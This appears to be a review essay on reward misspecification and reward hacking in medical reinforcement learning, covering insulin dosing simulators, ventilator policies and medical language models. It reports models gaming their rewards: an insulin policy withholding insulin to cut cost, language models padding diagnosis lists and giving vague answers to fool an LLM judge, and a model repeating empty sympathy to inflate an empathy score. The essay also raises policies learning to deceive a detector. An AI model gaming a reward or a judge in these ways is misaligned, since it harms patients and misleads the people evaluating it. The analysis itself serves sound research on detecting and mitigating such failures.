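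In four of the nine pairs, three in traffic and one in COVID restrictions, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, while larger ones parked it on the slip road. The average speed of all cars rose because those already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the parked car never reached its destination. The true reward also fell in the glucose pair, but without a sudden drop.

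The glucose result also comes only from varying network size. Pan and colleagues varied training length only in the Atari game, where the true reward first rose and then fell. They tested the effect of action precision in the traffic setting and of observation quality in the COVID setting.

This case is a weak example of a policy breaking clinical norms, because a diabetes doctor would mostly approve of lowering glucose risk by giving more insulin. The proxy reward is much closer to the clinical goal than the other reward is. The policy does harm a patient who can't afford the insulin, but that harm comes from the price.

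### A detector for policies that have gone wrong

A sudden jump is hard to predict from smaller networks, so Pan and colleagues proposed detecting bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their detector needs a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. It runs the unknown policy in the simulator and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the same state. It then takes the average or range of these differences over the run as a single score. A high score means the unknown policy behaves unlike the trusted one.

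Accuracy here means the chance that the detector gives a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Across three versions of the detector and five tasks, accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every version fell below 60% on at least one task. In the COVID task, one version was 45.2% accurate and another 88.1%, and nobody would know in advance which to use.

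These figures come from only 10 to 23 policies per task. In the smallest task, 81.0% accuracy means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies as acceptable or problematic by their true reward, and the test left out the ambiguous ones, which would have been the hardest to classify.

Pan and colleagues did not test the detector on glucose control. The detector measures difference from the trusted policy rather than harm, so it would flag a better treatment as readily as a worse one. Pan and colleagues also warn that policies trained to avoid detection might learn to deceive the detector.

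### The same simulator with the roles reversed

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the glucose simulator as one of the settings Pan and colleagues studied, but it swaps the true and proxy rewards. Its true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and its proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin.

Pan and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the true reward. Its overview of the nine pairs gives the glucose objective as minimising health risk, but describes the fault as using risk in place of cost. The main text treats cost as the true reward, and the comparison in dollars shows a failure only if that is right. Later papers have followed Laidlaw and colleagues' version, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward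 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026).

The two sets of results therefore can't support each other. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks made treatment more expensive, but did not find that they made patients sicker. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cost reward can ruin a patient's health, but did not vary network size. Neither experiment shows that more capable programs do more harm to simulated diabetics, though a reader might draw that conclusion from combining the papers.

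The reversal also shows how much depends on which goal is labeled "true". Lowering risk costs more money, and the simulator provides no basis for deciding which matters more. A policy clearly breaks clinical norms only in Laidlaw and colleagues' version, where health is the goal.

### What a cost reward did to the patient

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some reasonable existing way of acting. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

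The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold for hacking, which the looser idea of unwanted behaviour lacks. But the threshold depends on the base policy, so if that policy is poor, another policy could exploit the proxy severely and still not count as hacking it.

For glucose, the base policy imitated a PID controller, a standard automatic controller that commercial insulin pumps use. Under the base policy, cost correlated with health risk. A policy trained on cost alone scored −599,000 on health, compared with −72,600 for the base policy. A full run has 5,760 readings over 20 days. If the totals cover full runs, the average risk per reading was 104, compared with 12.6 for the base policy. On the Magni index, which Liu, Sun and Zheng name as the health measure, a steady glucose of either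 about 35 or about 590 mg/dL would give a risk of 104. The higher level is far more likely for a policy that saves on insulin.

The reward probably explains this. Pan and colleagues describe a cost that includes insulin and emergency visits for hypoglycaemia, but they mention no cost for high glucose. If high glucose adds no cost, the cheapest policy gives almost no insulin, which avoids both expenses. The policy did earn a high proxy reward, so this is reward hacking in the strict sense, whereas the blood pressure example in sepsis showed only the risk of it.

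### Keeping a policy near a reference

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to let the policy pursue the proxy but penalise it for straying from the base policy. It maximises

J(π) − λ √χ²

where J(π) is the average proxy reward and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's situations differ from the base policy's:

χ² = Σ p² / q − 1

The sum runs over all combinations of state and dose. For each combination, p is the share of time the new policy spends there, and q is the base policy's share.

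In a simplified example with invented numbers, there are only two states, glucose above and below 300 mg/dL, and glucose is in the higher state 1% of the time under the base policy. A new policy that raises this to 2% has a √χ² of 0.1. One that raises it to 50% has a √χ² of 4.9, because it often leads to a state that is rare under the base policy.

The penalty comes from a proof. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then the true reward improves by at least

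(1 / r) × [proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

with improvements measured in standard deviations under the base policy. When r is 0.8, the first policy in the example needs a proxy improvement of just over 0.06 to guarantee that it is no worse than the base policy. The second needs almost 3. The guarantee holds only if the policy never enters a state that the base policy never visits, since the correlation says nothing about such states.

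A simpler penalty would compare only the doses that the two policies give in the same state, as developers commonly do with language models. In glucose control this can miss the problem. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks similar dose by dose, but over hundreds of steps glucose drifts far out of range. (Pan and colleagues' detector also compares actions, so it might have struggled with such a policy.)

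Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of penalty, using two common measures of difference, chi-squared and KL divergence. Each score is the median of five training runs. The last column is again calculated assuming full runs.

| Policy | Health score | Average risk per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reward, no penalty | −599,000 | 104 |
| Base policy | −72,600 | 12.6 |
| Cost reward, penalty on doses (chi-squared) | −74,800 | 13.0 |
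| Cost reward, penalty on doses (KL) | −73,400 | 12.7 |
| Cost reward, penalty on states and doses (KL) | −48,900 | 8.5 |
| Cost reward, penalty on states and doses (chi-squared) | −47,600 | 8.3 |
| Trained directly on health | −43,400 | 7.5 |

The dose penalties prevented the severe failure but did not improve on the base policy. The policy trained with a penalty on both states and doses closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and one trained directly on the health score, even though it was trained without that score.

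The policy was not trained on the true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues used that reward to choose the best of several penalty strengths to report. A designer would not have the true reward in practice, as Liu, Sun and Zheng point out. The choice of strength matters a great deal. Of seven strengths for the chi-squared penalty on states and doses, three produced policies that beat the base policy. The three weakest fell short of it, and so did the strongest, with a score of −113,300. That last result is odd, because a strong penalty should hold a policy close to the base policy. The method estimates the penalty with another neural network, and that estimate or the training may have gone wrong.

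Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. They also chose their settings by that worst case, so they didn't need the true reward. Across several simulated environments, their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and were competitive on the true reward. For glucose they assumed a correlation of 0.9, but concede that nobody has a principled way to choose this number.

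Staying near a reference policy also helps less when the reference is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used one that imitated a few expert demonstrations, and it was too weak for any of the penalties they tried to work. They corrected the cost reward instead. Their program paired simulated courses from the current policy and the reference, had a judge pick the better of each pair, and lowered the reward for whatever had led to the worse one. The resulting policy outperformed the reference. But when they optimised the repaired reward for longer, glucose control eventually got worse, as expected from Goodhart's law.

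Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from the simulator's own health score, with some random error, instead of asking doctors, because expert judgements would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that a program can recover a goal already written as a formula. Clinicians comparing 20-day glucose charts might disagree with each other or care about something the formula omits.

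### What a simulated patient can and cannot show

The sepsis studies relied on hospital records, which made it hard to separate a bad reward from a bad estimate. A simulator can separate them because it runs the policy and calculates both the proxy and the true reward from what happens. The −599,000 was therefore measured directly rather than estimated off-policy. This is close to the ideal test of running a policy on a million patients, and it isolates reward misspecification.

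However, the measurement holds only for the simulated patient. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues found that some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane from moving, and a glucose policy could similarly exploit an error in the simulator's equations. It would then earn a reward in the simulator that it would not earn in a real patient. Using the simulator to predict how a policy will do outside it therefore reintroduces estimation error.

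The health score is also limited because it depends on glucose alone and does not measure ketoacidosis. A patient with type 1 diabetes who stayed near 590 mg/dL for lack of insulin would need hospital treatment long before day 20, but the simulation can continue as long as glucose stays below its upper limit.

Most simulators also assume that the program controls the insulin directly. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in practice doctors prescribe background insulin rates and change them infrequently. In its simulator, the program recommends mealtime insulin and food, and the patient may not comply. Researchers have tried some insulin policies on real patients, which tests these assumptions more directly.

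### Reporting hypoglycaemia separately

An average risk score can hide dangerous glucose lows, so a study has to report them separately to show that a policy is safe. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) separately reports time in range, time below 70 mg/dL and mean glucose for the last 14 days of a 44-day simulation of each virtual adult. It also caps each dose at 3 units and enforces a short wait between doses, regardless of the reward. Time below 70 is still a coarse measure, since it counts an hour at 69 the same as an hour at 40.

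*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots reward, time in range and average risk separately for three simulated patients, so a reader could spot a policy that earned more reward while glucose control got worse. But time in range doesn't show whether the other readings were too low or too high, and average risk combines lows and highs, so a reader can't tell whether a policy that improved on both measures led to more hypoglycaemia.

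Luo's (2025) thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, covers both hospital records and simulated patients. It treats predicting hypoglycaemia in intensive care as a separate task from learning insulin doses. Luo also had general-purpose language models choose doses for simulated patients. The models sometimes matched or beat policies trained by reinforcement learning, but they also confused units and recommended unsafe doses. A good average score would not rule out such errors, and a single large overdose can be fatal.

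## Ventilator settings: oxygen levels, survival and lung injury

Ventilation has no single measurement that shows both too little treatment and too much, as blood glucose does in insulin dosing. Blood oxygen responds to a new ventilator setting within minutes, but any lung injury the setting causes develops over days, and no monitor shows it directly. A policy rewarded for oxygen levels could therefore score well hour by hour while damaging the lungs.

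### Three settings and the norm of small breaths

Most learned policies control three settings. Tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs after each breath out to stop the air sacs collapsing. The fraction of inspired oxygen (FiO₂) ranges from 21%, as in room air, to 100%. Raising any of them can increase blood oxygen but can also cause harm. Large breaths and high PEEP can overstretch the lungs, high PEEP can also reduce the heart's output, and concentrated oxygen is toxic to lung tissue.

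Doctors set tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, by predicted body weight, which depends on height and sex, because gaining weight does not enlarge the lungs. A man's predicted weight in kilograms is 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4), so a man 178 cm tall has a predicted weight of 73 kg whatever he actually weighs. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which parts of the lungs collapse or fill with fluid, the norm is 6 ml per kilogram of predicted weight, or about 440 ml for this man. *Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation Strategies in ARDS*, a 2025 review, explains that small breaths protect the healthy part of the lung from overstretching and let the collapsed part rest. Doctors also try to keep the plateau pressure, measured during a pause at the end of a breath in, below 30 cm of water.

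### Better gas exchange and more deaths

Before 2000, doctors traditionally gave breaths of 10 to 15 ml/kg. The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, later wrote that larger breaths were more comfortable and better for maintaining gas exchange, although some clinicians suspected from laboratory studies that large breaths injured the lungs (ARDSNet, 2003). A program rewarded for blood oxygen would probably have chosen large breaths too.

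The network's trial, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), randomised 861 patients to start at either 12 or 6 ml/kg.

| | Larger breaths | Smaller breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tidal volume, days 1 to 3 | 11.8 ml/kg | 6.2 ml/kg |
| Mean plateau pressure, days 1 to 3 | 33 cm of water | 25 cm of water |
| Died before going home breathing unaided | 39.8% | 31.0% |
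| Days without a ventilator, of the first 28 | 10 | 12 |

The smaller breaths prevented about one death for every 11 patients, and the investigators stopped the trial early. *Higher vs lower PEEP in ARDS*, a commentary on a later trial by the same network, describes the resulting advice to limit the pressure by giving smaller breaths, even if oxygenation worsens in the short term.

Lower blood oxygen is not necessarily safer. In the trial reported in *Liberal or Conservative Oxygen* (Barrot, 2020), 44.4% of ARDS patients with a low oxygen target had died by day 90, compared with 30.4% of those with a higher one. The trial stopped early, after only 205 patients, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 to 27.2 percentage points. Observational evidence on whether high FiO₂ is linked to death is mixed. *Hyperoxemia and excess oxygen use in early acute respiratory distress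 syndrome* found no link after accounting for the severity of lung injury, while an earlier analysis of ARDS Network patients had found one.

The two trials' results are compatible because the trials changed different things. Blood oxygen can rise because the patient gets bigger breaths or because the air contains more oxygen, and these may affect survival quite differently. A reward based only on blood oxygen is the same in both cases.

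### VentAI and a reward for survival alone

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, avoided this problem by rewarding only survival. They built their policy, VentAI, using the AI Clinician's method, including its reward of ±100. They sorted patients from the same Boston database into 650 states and divided each of the three ventilator settings into seven levels, giving 343 combinations.

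This kind of reward does not account for lung injury unless it kills the patient. A policy could receive the full +100 for a patient who is still on a ventilator at day 90 or who goes home with badly scarred lungs.

VentAI did not obviously do this, and it moved towards the norm without being given it. The shares below are calculated from the changes Peine and colleagues report across 36,225 decisions. The remaining decisions were for breaths below 2.5 ml/kg.

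| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | Doctors | VentAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5–5 | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| 5–7.5 | 17.0% | 51.5% |
| 7.5–10 | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Above 10 | 19.0% | 8.8% |

The first row is more worrying than the second, which contains the 6 ml/kg norm and is the one Peine and colleagues emphasise. Doctors chose breaths of 2.5 to 5 ml/kg only 47 times, while VentAI chose them about 2,450 times. If such breaths were equally rare in the training data, which was about three times as large, the policy learned their effects from roughly 140 decisions spread over 650 states. Some very ill patients may benefit from breaths this small, as Peine and colleagues note, but 140 decisions are far too few to identify them. This looks like the same problem the AI Clinician had with rare treatments, although confirming it would require a count by state.

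VentAI also changed the settings more often than doctors did throughout the 72 hours it covered. Its developers see this as a strength because it adapts treatment to the individual patient. But the reward function includes no penalty for changing settings, and a policy that looks up its advice by state will also change that advice whenever noisy readings move a patient from one state to another.

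They illustrate the point with two men who died within 90 days. Doctors changed the men's ventilator settings 16 and 5 times, while VentAI would have changed them 23 and 25 times, for rewards of +96 and +98. Without discounting, those rewards correspond to survival chances of 98% and 99%. One man had end-stage kidney disease, and the other was 82 and had fluid around his lungs. Neither man received VentAI's settings, so the rewards are only the model's predictions. They are about as implausible as the recovery that the rebuilt AI Clinician predicted for the man with lung cancer.

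The main comparison between VentAI and doctors is also weak. VentAI's best policy had an estimated value of 92.0 on the test patients, against 51.1 for doctors. A value of 51.1 would correspond to a mortality of about 24%, but only 15.8% of the patients had died by 90 days. Peine and colleagues also report that VentAI scored 20.9 points above the doctors' observed results, which puts the doctors at about 71. Nearly half of the 41-point lead therefore comes from scoring the doctors too low.

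### Adding a score of illness

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added an intermediate reward to survival. Their policy, DeepVent, gets +1 or −1 at the end for survival or death at 90 days. At every earlier step, it gets the change in a modified APACHE II score, a measure of how far a patient's readings are from healthy, divided by the score's full range. (The printed formula rewards a rising score, which means a sicker patient, but the text describes a reward for improvement, so this is probably a misprint.)

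The designers sensibly removed FiO₂ and breathing rate from the score, so that the policy could not earn reward just by choosing normal-looking settings, but they kept blood acidity. Small breaths clear less carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acidic, and doctors often accept this to protect the lungs. When a patient's blood is too acidic, the quickest way to improve the score with a ventilator may therefore be to give the large breaths that ARDSNet found harmful.

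The survival reward should outweigh this, but DeepVent's discount factor was only 0.75 per four-hour step. At the start of an 18-step course, the final reward is multiplied by 0.75¹⁷, or 0.0075, so the difference between survival and death is 0.015. If the modified score keeps the usual APACHE II points, its range is about 44, and a one-point improvement in the first four hours adds 1/44, or 0.023, to the reward, which is more than that difference. The published value estimates, such as 0.502 for doctors, are too high for a discount factor of 0.75 over a full course, so they were apparently calculated with a milder discount and would not show the problem.

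DeepVent does not seem to have exploited this. Most of its recommended tidal volumes were between 5 and 7.5 ml/kg. It used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data. A comparison program without this correction often recommended more than 15 ml/kg. Its estimated value was above 1, which is impossible when the best outcome earns 1. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the dangerous breaths to overestimated values for rare treatments, and the impossible estimate supports that explanation. In that case, estimation error caused a severe breach of the norm even though the reward was no worse than DeepVent's.

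DeepVent and VentAI recommend different PEEP levels, although both learned from the Boston database with survival as the main aim. DeepVent mostly recommended 0 to 5 cm of water, while VentAI used that range about a quarter less often than doctors did and favoured 5 to 9. Kondrup and colleagues defend DeepVent's low PEEP by citing the usual starting value of 5 and the complications of high pressures, while Peine and colleagues cite meta-analyses in ARDS to support VentAI's higher PEEP. When researchers can find clinical support for either result, agreement with some of the literature is a weak test of a policy.

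### How much weight to give oxygenation

A designer who combines survival with measurements in a reward has to decide how much weight to give each. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much this weighting matters in 1,118 intensive-care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19. Their policies set PEEP and FiO₂. The intermediate reward was based mostly on changes in two measures of gas exchange, and the final reward on death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge.

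One of the two measures was the ratio of blood oxygen to FiO₂. Dividing by FiO₂ keeps the policy from scoring better just by turning up the oxygen. If doubling FiO₂ from 40% to 80% raises blood oxygen from 80 to 120 mmHg, for example, the ratio falls from 200 to 150. The policy can still score better by raising PEEP, which often improves oxygenation. But according to *Higher vs lower PEEP in ARDS*, higher PEEP did not improve outcomes in patients already receiving small breaths.

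Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models with six weightings of the two rewards, from 0.25 to 8, and derived two policies from each model. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well under the weighting used in their training. When the researchers scored these policies with the other five weightings, only 9,635 (56%) still did well.

They also write that small changes in a reward can profoundly affect a policy, but they cite Lu and colleagues' work on sepsis for this. Their own weights differed by a factor of up to 32, and the second test changed the scoring without retraining the policies. The test usefully shows that many policies score well only under the priorities they were trained on, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the policies themselves are to a small change in the reward. Passing the test is also reassuring only if gas exchange deserves a high weight, which ARDSNet gives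 reason to doubt.

One model that passed both tests was biased against a single combination, PEEP of 10 to 14 with FiO₂ of 80 to 100%. Its recommendations looked reasonable, and the researchers found the bias only by plotting its values for each action. They also tried limiting every policy to one step up or down from the current settings. This prevents the sudden swings that VentAI could make, but they acknowledge that it also rules out a large increase when a patient suddenly needs one.

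### Ventilator-free days

Clinical trials of ventilation often count ventilator-free days, usually the number of the first 28 days that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. In the standard version, a patient who dies scores zero. The measure reflects some harm that survival alone does not, because injured lungs take longer to recover. In the ARDSNet trial, the group with lower mortality also had more ventilator-free days.

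Survival and ventilator-free days can also conflict. Suppose 30% of patients die under one treatment and survivors need 14 of 28 days on a ventilator, for an average of 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 ventilator-free days. Under another, 35% die but survivors need only 12 days, for an average of 0.65 × 16 = 10.4. A policy rewarded for ventilator-free days would choose the second treatment, and five more patients in every hundred would die.

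Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, built a reward on this measure together with intensive-care doctors, as part of a European project with 15 partners. For each hour on the ventilator, the reward is

r = (share of readings in the safe range) − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / maximum)

The share is weighted, w sets how much ventilator-free days count, and the maximum number of those days is 28 or 30. Subtracting 1 is meant to prevent the policy from staying in the safe range longer than necessary.

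The doctors chose seven readings and a safe range for each. Three of them (oxygen pressure in arterial blood and two measures of oxygen saturation) measure nearly the same thing and carry half the total weight. The ranges have upper limits, so a policy can't gain by continually pushing oxygen higher. But the safe range for oxygen pressure is 55 to 80 mmHg, and the low-oxygen target in Barrot's trial also started at 55. A policy would earn full credit for holding a patient at 56 and none at 85. The reward doesn't include tidal volume or airway pressure, so overstretched lungs affect it only if they delay recovery or disturb the other readings.

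Yousuf and colleagues also count ventilator-free days in an unusual way. They give patients who die after leaving the ventilator credit for the days between leaving it and dying, to distinguish them from patients who die on it. With a 30-day maximum, a patient who comes off on day 4 and dies on day 24 scores 20, the same as one who is ventilated for ten days and survives.

The policy receives the ventilator-free bonus every hour, so a longer stay can still earn more total reward. Yousuf and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the bonus shrinks to zero as the stay approaches the maximum, but it shrinks slowly enough that the extra hours can outweigh the decrease. With w = 1, a 30-day maximum and the 0.99 discount they used for one of their algorithms, a patient whose readings are all in range earns 36 over a two-day stay and 63 over an eight-day stay.

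For a sicker patient, the incentive is reversed. If half the weighted readings are out of range, surviving after 20 days of ventilation gives a total reward of about −17, while dying after one day gives about −11 because death has no separate penalty. Both examples depend on w, and nobody has shown that a policy exploits either incentive. The estimated value of the doctors' treatment was −8.8, so for the average patient the hourly penalties outweighed the bonuses.

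Yousuf and colleagues trained three policies on 12,572 patients from American and Swiss hospitals. All three had higher estimated values than the doctors, and the policies with higher values departed further from recorded practice. The researchers recommend the most cautious policy, with an estimated value of −6.9, as the one clinicians are most likely to accept.

To support their reward, they report that a policy's values had a correlation of 0.37 with time in the safe ranges, compared with −0.04 under a mortality reward. This is close to circular, since time in range is part of their reward. The two rewards hardly differed on the primary aim, shorter ventilation, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.31 between value and length of stay.

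Yousuf and colleagues' most useful finding is that a policy can choose each tidal volume about as often as doctors do, yet give individual patients very different volumes from those doctors would give them. For example, it could recommend 6 ml/kg as often as doctors do but to the wrong patients. The earlier studies by Peine, Kondrup and their colleagues could miss this because they judged safety by comparing how often a policy and doctors chose each setting overall.

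Yousuf and colleagues also limited one of their policies to the 1,870 combinations of settings that occur in the data, out of 26,880 possible combinations. This removes combinations that doctors never use, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen. The policy could still give one patient a combination that was safe only for another, and they plan to add ventilation guidelines as a further safeguard.

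Clinicians have a smaller part in *medR* (2026), where a language model chooses the readings for the reward and doctors check its choices. Its ventilation policies, like IntelliLung's, have been scored only on past records. So has EZ-Vent, a policy trained on more than 26,000 cases. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*, a 2025 review, presents EZ-Vent as a prominent example. Yousuf and colleagues planned to begin a prospective study in German, Spanish and Polish hospitals later in 2025.

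## Language models trained on medical rewards

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models for medicine. Here the language model is the policy, whereas in *medR* it wrote the reward for a dosing policy. Its state is the conversation so far, and its action is the next reply. The tasks are mostly exam questions, diagnoses and consultations with simulated patients, and none of these models sets a dose.

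The reward can come from an answer key, as in a multiple-choice exam. For free text, developers often use a second language model as a judge, which compares the reply with a reference answer or scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. During training, the model typically writes several replies to the same prompt. The training program scores them all and adjusts the model to make replies that score above the group's average more likely.

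The program measures the training reward directly, as in the insulin simulator. So if a high-scoring reply is still poor medicine, the fault is in the reward, including any weakness in the judge.

### Right answers without the reasoning

Grading against an answer key tests a model's final answer but not its reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) studied this in two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, using questions from American medical licensing exams. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and the letter of its answer between another. Sometimes a model skipped the reasoning. For a question about a man with itchy, watery eyes, it wrote only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment, then gave the letter. In other cases, a model reasoned step by step but put the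 reasoning outside the tags.

A model that puts its reasoning in the wrong place breaks only a format rule, and its medical answer may be sound. Leaving out the reasoning matters more because a doctor can't check the answer, but the answer can still be correct. Ketotifen, for example, is a standard treatment for eye allergies.

Tarek and Beheshti added two penalties to the reward. One applies when the reasoning closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other when too many words come before the reasoning. They trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 from the same exam set and 200 from a broader set of health questions. The table gives the share of answers that met the conditions for either penalty.

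| | Before training | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same exam set | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, broader set | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, same exam set | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, broader set | 57% | 45% | 20% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. But Qwen broke the rules most often before any training, when it had no reward to exploit, so most of its violations look like a failure to follow instructions. Only the rise in Llama's violations from 3% to 11% looks like reward hacking, and the penalties did not bring the rate back down to 3%. On the broader set, Llama did worst with the penalties.

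These rates come from the same rules as the penalties, so a model could lower them by padding its reasoning with text unlike the stock phrases. The independent checks are weak. On the exam set, accuracy rose from 34% to 40% for Qwen and from 41% to 42% for Llama. On the broader set, it stayed at 19% for Qwen and fell from 20% to 15% for Llama. Two other language models judged 50 of Llama's answers, and their scores for reasoning quality and reward hacking were almost uncorrelated with each other.

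Fifteen people also compared the repaired Llama with the untrained one and reportedly chose the repaired one more than five times as often. With 150 choices spread over four options, a preference that strong would give a chi-square statistic of at least 27. The reported value is 13.4, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

### Diagnoses too vague to be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 959 pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests. In a second round, it gets test results and names one disease. Because the same disease can have several names, a 32-billion-parameter model judged whether the true diagnosis was on the list.

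The model raised its score in two ways. It added rare diseases to every case, and occasionally one of them was right. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them as matches for many different diseases. Hua and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

Both behaviours arose in ordinary training, and both break the clinical norm that a list of possible diagnoses should guide the next tests. A pathologist who receives "metastatic tumour" or ten unrelated diseases has little idea what to test for. Long lists also lead to unnecessary tests, because the model requests tests to tell the candidates apart.

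Part of the remedy was a reward that depends on rank. If the true diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the reward is

e^(−i/τ) / Σ e^(−j/τ)

where the sum runs over positions 1 to n and τ controls how quickly the reward falls down the list. Hua and colleagues prove that a shorter list always earns more if the true diagnosis keeps its position. However, the difference can be tiny. In the first round they set τ to 0.8, so a correct diagnosis at the top earns 0.715 on a list of five and 0.713 on a list of ten. The five extra diseases cost almost nothing, but they also gain almost nothing, because a correct diagnosis in sixth place earns about 0.001. Under a simple reward of 1 for any match, it would earn full credit.

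The average list had 9.6 diagnoses under the simple reward and 7.4 under the final reward, which used a higher τ once test results were available. List length doesn't depend on a judge's assessment, so the drop is good evidence that the final reward reduced padding.

The other part was a stricter judge. If any diagnosis on the list contradicts the facts of the case, the model gets no credit for the list and loses 0.3. The same happens if a diagnosis is too vague, which the judge tests against the alternatives that the original pathologists considered. For example, if the true diagnosis is Kaposi sarcoma and the alternatives were angiosarcoma and haemangioma, "vascular tumour" is too vague because it fits all three. But only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of alternatives, so the judge couldn't make this comparison for most cases.

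One published example suggests that the problem remained. A 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid that was Kaposi sarcoma. The trained model listed ten possible diagnoses, and Kaposi sarcoma was not among them. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumour" and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign and do not spread. Hua and colleagues present this list as a vague first answer that the model made precise after it received the test results.

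Three other language models scored the final system and judged that its first-round list contained the true diagnosis in 64.8% of cases. This scoring is less independent than it looks because the models were told to accept "a close approximation" of the true diagnosis and were not given the check for vagueness, so a broad answer could still pass.

The second round is a better test because the model has to name one disease. It was right in 38.2% of cases, compared with 30.1% for a model of the same size that learned by imitating worked examples. A human expert who checked 50 cases put the figure at 34%. The training seems to have improved diagnosis, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty or the stricter judge.

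### Sympathy and agreement

A consultation has no single right answer at each turn, so developers often use a rubric. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to interview simulated patients. The same base model, Qwen3-8B, also played the patient and the judge. After each reply, the judge gave eight scores S from −5 to 5, and the reward was their weighted average, scaled to run from −1 to 1:

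r = Σ wS / (5 Σ w)

Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each have a weight of 1, information gathering has 0.8, faithfulness to a real doctor's reply and completeness each have 0.7, and empathy and humility each have 0.5. A separate reward at the end depends on whether the diagnosis is correct.

Early in training, the model sometimes repeated empathetic statements that contained little information, which raised its empathy score. The training was not designed to provoke this, and Lai and colleagues noticed it while reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. They describe the instances as minor and give no rate.

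Sympathy is part of good care, but offering it instead of asking questions breaks a clinical norm. In one test case, the patient at first mentions only a four-day cough, and the doctor has to ask about phlegm to learn that he has coughed up half a litre of blood. A model that used all ten of its turns to comfort him could miss this emergency.

The fix adjusted the weights and added a veto. Any negative safety score set the whole reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy set it to −0.75. In one example, a patient with a month of bronchitis had taken unnamed over-the-counter medicines. The model asked about humidifiers and chest tightness but not about the medicines. It scored 4 for accuracy and 3 for reasoning but −2 for safety. The weighted average would have been 0.33, but the veto set the reward to −1.

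The veto penalises dangerous or wrong replies, but not necessarily empty ones. A reply that offers only sympathy might score 5 for safety, empathy and humility, −5 for completeness and 0 for everything else. It would avoid the veto and receive a reward of 0.21. A typical informative reply receives more (one published example received 0.72), so training should still favour the informative reply. But raising the empathy score from 0 to 5 adds 0.08 to the reward of any reply that avoids the veto. Training compares replies with each other, so this difference is enough to favour the more effusive of two otherwise equal replies.

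The rubric also treats recommending specific medications as grounds for the lowest safety score, even when the drug is appropriate, although the model's instructions ask for a treatment plan. Avoiding drug names may be sensible for a public chatbot, but a doctor who never named a drug would not be giving normal care.

Lai and colleagues tested the veto by training a version without it. On 500 test cases, nine replies (1.8%) had a negative safety score without the veto, compared with four (0.8%) with it. That difference could easily be chance, and the judge used in training also gave these scores.

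Their independent tests cover the whole system. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores against rubrics, the model's score rose from 25.1 before training to 36.3 after. On a second benchmark, MAQuE, empathy rose from 43 to 94 and coverage of relevant questions from 34 to 39, so the model became more empathetic without covering fewer relevant questions. Five people without medical training also preferred its conversations for clarity, a criterion that included concision. None of these tests counted repeated phrases or compared the model before and after the repair.

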